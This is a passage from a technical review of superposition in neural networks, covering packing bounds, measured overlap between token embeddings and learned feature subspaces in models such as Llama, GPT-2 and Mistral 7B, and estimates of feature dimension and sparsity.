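The limit holds for any activation function and any wiring of the network, even if the network errs on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below one half. The limit depends partly on the order of the outputs. When only the set of outputs matters and errors are allowed, the argument gives a limit of order d² in many cases.

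Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. In the simplest case, each output has its own random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in that set when on. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU then leaves a positive value only where both inputs are on, apart from noise where the sets overlap. Further steps remove this noise. The full construction computes n ANDs with width of order √n log n, but it assumes a small fixed number of active inputs. Allowing s active inputs adds a factor that grows exponentially with s. According to Adler and Shavit, a later study found the same mechanism in small networks trained by gradient descent.

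Even a single threshold layer needs more width to compute ANDs than to read the original features. Li and colleagues consider a layer that computes every pairwise AND of features stored in random directions. Its threshold must separate the weakest pair of active features from the strongest active feature combined with the strongest inactive one. With s active features and n = s⁴, this takes a width of about 50s ln s, compared with 18s ln s for reading the features. The next layer would have to store s(s − 1)/2 active outputs, or 1,225 for 50 active features.

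Adler and Shavit's theorem covers on-off features, but their counting argument extends to subspaces. Suppose each of n outputs applies its own r × r matrix, such as a rotation by a particular angle, to some input feature. Specifying each output then takes log n bits to identify the input and about r² numbers for the matrix. If each number has a constant number of bits, n can be at most of order d²/(r² + log n). This limit has the same order for planes as for on-off features, and it falls in proportion to 1/r² when r is large.

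Work on constructions is less advanced. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, outlines how to compress many small networks into a large one and concludes that the number that fits depends on their total parameter count. This agrees with the factor of r² in the counting argument, since a small network of width r has order r² parameters per layer. The post's error calculation for several layers was wrong, because the noise grows too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the construction.

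The closest test for planes is *Rotations in Superposition*, which uses hand-written weights to perform many conditional rotations of two-dimensional features in one network. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when the number of small circuits, times the square of the ratio of circuit width to network width, is below 0.004. Without superposition, the number of circuits that fit side by side is the network's width divided by the width of each circuit. The condition allows more circuits than that only if the network is over 250 times as wide as each circuit. According to the same comment, networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition.

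## Overlap measured in trained models, 2025 to 2026

A trained model could pack its features better or worse than random subspaces. Researchers have measured the overlap between token embeddings, which are single directions, and between groups of directions that an autoencoder learns.

### Token embeddings

Every language model has a table of token embeddings, the vectors with which it starts processing each token, although nobody has a complete list of its feature directions. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between these embeddings in 45 open models. Most pairs of tokens are unrelated, so Guha takes the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as the overlap ε allowed in a model between unrelated directions. Cosines above ε tend to belong to related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats".

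ε is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14, which are mostly narrower. Nearly all of those 14 use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict the next token. Guha concludes that the embeddings of the 14 models do not use superposition, because the average cosine is well above zero. The models' features still might, since Garg and colleagues constructed feature directions with cosines of about 0.9 that a linear map can read.

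In the models with low ε, the directions are close to orthogonal, but less so than random directions would be. Random directions have a mean overlap of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so ε would be 2/√d.

| Model | Width d | Measured ε | ε for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
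| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

In all 31 models, ε is higher than it would be for random directions. Guha observes that ε tends to fall as models get wider and suggests, among other explanations, that large models have less capacity in exchange for more reliable readings. But random directions also overlap less in wider spaces, and their overlap falls faster than ε does.

To convert ε into a number of directions, Guha used gradient descent to make the largest cosine among n vectors as small as possible, with n up to 32,000 and d up to 4,096. The results fit

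n ≈ d exp(dε²/1.293).

The usual formula for random directions lacks the factor d. Including this factor makes the overlap depend on n/d, and reduced the average error of the fit from 975% to 8%. For Llama 2 7B, with ε = 0.0645, a version with more fitted constants gives about 40 million directions.

The formula describes only what one optimisation method achieved, although Guha calls the number it gives an upper bound. The algebraic arrangement of 4.2 million planes in 4,096 dimensions has a block coherence of 0.0221, so taking one direction from each plane gives 4.2 million directions with cosines no larger than that, whereas Guha's formula allows about 19,000. The estimates for real models also extrapolate from 32,000 vectors to millions or billions. Small changes in ε change these estimates by orders of magnitude, so Guha warns that their absolute values are unreliable.

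Guha also argues that training packs directions more efficiently than chance, because the formula for random directions would allow only 277 in Llama 2 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. But that formula requires every pair's cosine to be at most ε, and a few percent of pairs exceed it. By the same definition, 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an ε of 0.031, about half the value for Llama 2 7B.

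Overlap depends much more on the width than on the number of directions. Among 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, a typical direction has a cosine of about 0.14 with its closest neighbour. Among ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the figure is about 0.08. Careful placement would reduce the overlap in 768 dimensions. Guha's formula gives a largest cosine of about 0.07 for 16,000 optimised directions, and the Welch bound, a lower limit on that cosine, is 0.035.

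All of these figures are for single directions.

### Learned groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The subspace-aware autoencoder introduced by Dalili and Mahdavi in 2026 gives each dictionary entry a group of r directions, where a standard sparse autoencoder gives it one. For each activation vector, it computes r coordinates per group, keeps the s groups whose coordinate vectors are longest, and adds up their contributions. A penalty on the singular values of each group's map encourages the use of fewer dimensions where possible.

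Ordinary autoencoders break multidimensional features into pieces. If a feature fills the unit circle in a plane, an autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time needs 16 directions to reconstruct every point within an error of 0.1. It needs only two if it can use both at once. The standard sparsity penalty also favours extra directions. It adds up the coordinates, so a point on the circle halfway between two basis vectors has a penalty of √2 with the basis alone, but only 1 if a third direction passes through the point. The 13 million features that Anthropic's autoencoder found could therefore include many fragments of the same feature.

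In general, if an autoencoder uses at most k < r directions at once, the number it needs for an r-dimensional feature of length t grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((r − k)/k) when the permitted error ε shrinks. Dalili and Mahdavi extend this result to activations with several active features, on the condition that

μ(2s − 1) < 1.

This is the familiar limit s < ½(1 + 1/μ) in another form. The other active features can change the part of the activation in the feature's subspace by at most μst, so the theorem replaces ε with the sum of ε, μst and a noise term.

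Some learned groups correspond to features the model uses. One group in Mistral 7B contains the full ring of months. In prompts where the next word should be a month, removing the activation's component in that group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. Removing the components of other groups changed that probability by less than two percentage points.

Dalili and Mahdavi also measured the overlap between groups in GPT-2. They took the 500 most active of 2,048 six-dimensional groups, kept the directions that explained 90% of the variance in each group's output, and computed the largest cosine for every pair of groups. The median was 0.131, and 0.16% of pairs were above 0.5.

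The median is close to chance. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically have a largest cosine of 0.13, and two six-dimensional ones 0.15. As with the embeddings, nothing suggests a packing much better than random. About 200 pairs are above 0.5, which would practically never happen by chance, so some groups probably represent related properties or parts of the same feature.

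These measurements do not satisfy the theory's assumption. With a block coherence above 0.5, the condition allows only one active group, but this autoencoder activates ten. Even at the median overlap, μst would be 1.3t, more than the length of the feature, and the theorem would give no information. Better training could not fix this if every group used all six dimensions, because the block Welch bound for 2,048 six-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions is 0.086, which permits at most six active groups.

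However, the groups may differ from the model's own features. In a test on synthetic data, groups that represented one-dimensional features still used 4.2 dimensions on average with the singular-value penalty, and 7.1 without it. Groups with too many dimensions overlap more than the features they represent.

### Orthogonal groups

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from the idea that a model keeps different kinds of information in orthogonal subspaces and that superposition happens inside them. Features that exclude one another, such as "the previous token is 'the'" and "the previous token is 'under'", can share dimensions with little interference, while features that occur together benefit from separate ones.

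One test used a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues studied, with 12 dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20. At most one feature per group was active at a time. The network put each group in a five-dimensional subspace, and features overlapped within each group but not between groups.

For real models, Huang and Hahn search for a rotation of the activation space that splits it into such subspaces. If the split is right, activations projected onto one subspace should fall on a limited set of values, so each point should have a close neighbour. The method adjusts the rotation to shorten the distances between nearest neighbours and merges subspaces that share too much information.

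One experiment in GPT-2 Small replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different prompt. For information that earlier studies had traced through the model, the effect was mostly concentrated in a few subspaces. Its average concentration was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. Another experiment, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, used prompts that contradict a known fact, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace mainly affected whether the model recalled the true answer, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied the false one.

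Huang and Hahn suggest that each group of exclusive features can count as one multidimensional feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. On that reading, all principal angles between features are 90°, there are at most d/r features, and the packing bounds for subspaces don't force any overlap. If there are far more than d/r features and they spread evenly over the space, the principal angles between most pairs should have small nonzero cosines, with a root-mean-square value near √(r/d).

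In a rough comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi's measurements fit an even spread better than a split into orthogonal blocks. If GPT-2's 768 dimensions were split into 24 orthogonal blocks of 32, and the learned six-dimensional groups were divided evenly among them, about 4% of pairs of groups would lie in the same block, with a typical largest cosine of 0.7, and the remaining pairs would have a cosine of zero. The measured median was 0.131, and 0.16% of pairs were above 0.5.

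But this is weak evidence against orthogonal groups. Errors in estimating two orthogonal subspaces would also produce overlaps near the chance level, and larger blocks would produce fewer large cosines. Huang and Hahn's method cannot test whether the groups are orthogonal, because it imposes orthogonality. They suggest this assumption as one possible reason some of their smaller subspaces have no clear interpretation.

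### When overlap helps

Overlap can help when features are correlated, although packing theory treats it as harmful. If two features always have equal values x₁ and x₂, and each is stored with the same vector of length 1/√2, then reading either one gives ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is the correct value. Half of this value comes from interference, so the reading would be wrong without it.

Prieto and colleagues (2026) call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If the covariance matrix of n features has rank at most d, a linear map can recover all of them from d dimensions, however large n is. Principal component analysis finds such a map. Real data have only approximately low rank, so some error remains, but it shrinks as the variance concentrates in fewer components.

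Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can favour projecting onto d principal components over filtering out interference with a ReLU. Filtering requires feature directions of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights grows with n, while projection needs a sum of only d. According to Shi and colleagues, networks trained with this kind of penalty produced clusters and circles similar to those in language models.

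The limits on overlap still hold for correlated features, since they don't depend on the feature values. But the step from overlap to average error assumed independent values, so it fails for these features, and a spread-out packing may no longer be the best arrangement. The worst-case guarantees remain relevant for inputs that break the usual pattern, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the example above, where both readings are ½.

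Treating correlated features as one multidimensional feature also removes part of the difficulty. The bounds then apply between groups, where the dependence is weaker, but r is larger. This stops being useful if nearly all the features depend on one another.

Another remedy is to weight each overlap by how strongly the two features occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines effective interference as the inner product of two directions multiplied by the average product of their feature values. It is zero for features that never occur together, whatever the angle between them. If all pairs have the same average product, it is proportional to the ordinary overlap, so using a purely geometric measure implicitly treats all pairs of features as occurring together equally. For subspaces, the corresponding quantity would have to use the full matrix V_iᵀV_j,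 because the values of a multidimensional feature also have a direction.

### Interference confined to eigenspaces

A single bound for the whole space could also mislead if features interfere only within smaller parts of it. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies this through the eigenspaces of Σ w_iw_iᵀ, the single-direction version of the fusion frame operator. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so features that lie in different eigenspaces do not interfere.

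A feature can spread over several eigenspaces unless the features' capacities add up to the model's full width, the case Scherlis and colleagues described. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and widths of 16 to 512 dimensions, and the capacities added up to nearly the full width throughout.

When features are confined to eigenspaces, the packing bounds still apply in full within each eigenspace, using its own dimension and number of features. Suppose 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions divide into 64 eigenspaces of 64 dimensions, with about 156 planes in each. The counts must differ slightly, because equal counts would give equal eigenvalues and merge the eigenspaces. Fewer pairs interfere, but the block Welch bound on the worst overlap is about 0.16 within an eigenspace, roughly eight times the 0.02 for the whole space. In a tight fusion frame, the whole space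 is one eigenspace, so confinement does not prevent any pair from interfering.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Ivanov and colleagues verified full use of capacity only in toy networks and did not directly measure confinement in larger models. Even in the toy networks, features spread over more eigenspaces when they were active less often, and features in language models are very rarely active.

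### The choice of inner product

All of these measurements use the ordinary inner product, but a network's behaviour may not determine which inner product to use. If a linear layer computes Wh, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. The angles between vectors change unless D is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a change of scale.

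Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such matrices into trained image classifiers. In a small network for handwritten digits, the cosines between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, but every prediction stayed the same. In a convolutional network, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the activations. A measured angle of 85° between two feature subspaces could therefore partly result from the coordinates.

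The bounds still hold after any such change, because there are still n subspaces of dimension r in d dimensions and the block Welch bound applies to their block coherence. A suitable D can make a few linearly independent subspaces orthogonal, but not all n when nr exceeds d. D also does not affect whether subspaces intersect or whether an activation has a unique explanation with s active features.

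The alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proposed is also invariant. If M_i becomes DM_iDᵀ and S becomes DSDᵀ, the trace of M_iS⁻¹ stays the same, because this capacity measures what the best linear readout can recover, and that readout can undo the change of coordinates.

Angles depend on the inner product, so measuring them requires a reason to prefer one. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. This gives a definite standard but affects the comparison with packings. If feature values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whitening turns any arrangement that spans the space into one whose weighted sum Σ W_iW_iᵀ is the identity. An apparently tight fusion frame would then result from the whitening and would not show that training had found a good arrangement.

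The ordinary inner product is better justified in transformers, at least up to the learned scaling of individual coordinates, because most of them divide the activation vector by a measure of its ordinary length before each layer. A general matrix D changes these lengths, so adjusting the other weights no longer preserves the output exactly. Cain studied changes at a single hidden layer of small networks and left normalization and residual connections for later work. How strongly normalization constrains the angles in a language model is still an open question.

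### Feature dimension and the number of active features

The remaining inputs to the bounds are r, the dimension of a feature, and s, the number of features active at one token. Neither has a reliable estimate. The circles for days and months have r = 2, and many features may need only one direction.

Curved features can need more dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) analysed the curved representation of a count. A count is a single number, but its curve may bend through several dimensions, and r is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the curve.

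Bending helps in practice when a feature has many values. If a hundred points are evenly spaced on a unit circle, neighbours are 0.063 apart. If we add two more circles, on which the point moves two and three times as fast, and rescale the combined vector to length 1, the points lie in six dimensions and neighbours are 0.136 apart. The readout can then tolerate more than twice as much interference, while the typical interference grows by a factor of √3.

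Activations on related prompts give a rough upper range for r. Dalili and Mahdavi found that 14 dimensions explained 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations on prompts about time, and 33 on prompts about geography. Each set of prompts probably involves several features, so a single feature should need fewer dimensions. Huang and Hahn found larger subspaces, with 64 and 256 dimensions, but their method starts with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions and only merges them, so it cannot find smaller ones.

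Estimates of s come from autoencoders and depend on how strongly training enforces sparsity. A published autoencoder for Mistral 7B uses 285 directions per token on average, while the subspace-aware version was set to use ten groups of eight. The first probably counts some features several times, and the second may merge or omit some.

The table applies the bounds to these settings. The worst-case column gives the largest number of active features that the coherence condition could guarantee for the best arrangement of a dictionary of that size. Typical interference is calculated for independent features of length 1 with overlaps at the chance level.

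| Autoencoder | r | s | Worst-case limit on s | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single directions | 1 | 60 | 14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, groups | 6 | 20 | 6 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, single directions | 1 | 285 | 33 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B, groups | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0.13 |

Only the groups in Mistral 7B could satisfy the worst-case condition, and they would have to be arranged almost perfectly. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions typically have a largest cosine of about 0.076, which would lower the limit to seven.

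How reliably the day of the week can be read in Mistral 7B depends heavily on s, which is uncertain. If ten other features of length 1 are active, typical interference in the plane for days is 0.07, far below the 0.43 at which the reading can go wrong. If 285 are active, it is 0.37, and a projection readout would pick the wrong day about one time in ten. The second case is probably too pessimistic, since many of the 285 directions are likely to be only weakly active. For r from 1 to 10 and s from 10 to 300, typical interference in 4,096 dimensions ranges from 0.05 to 0.86.
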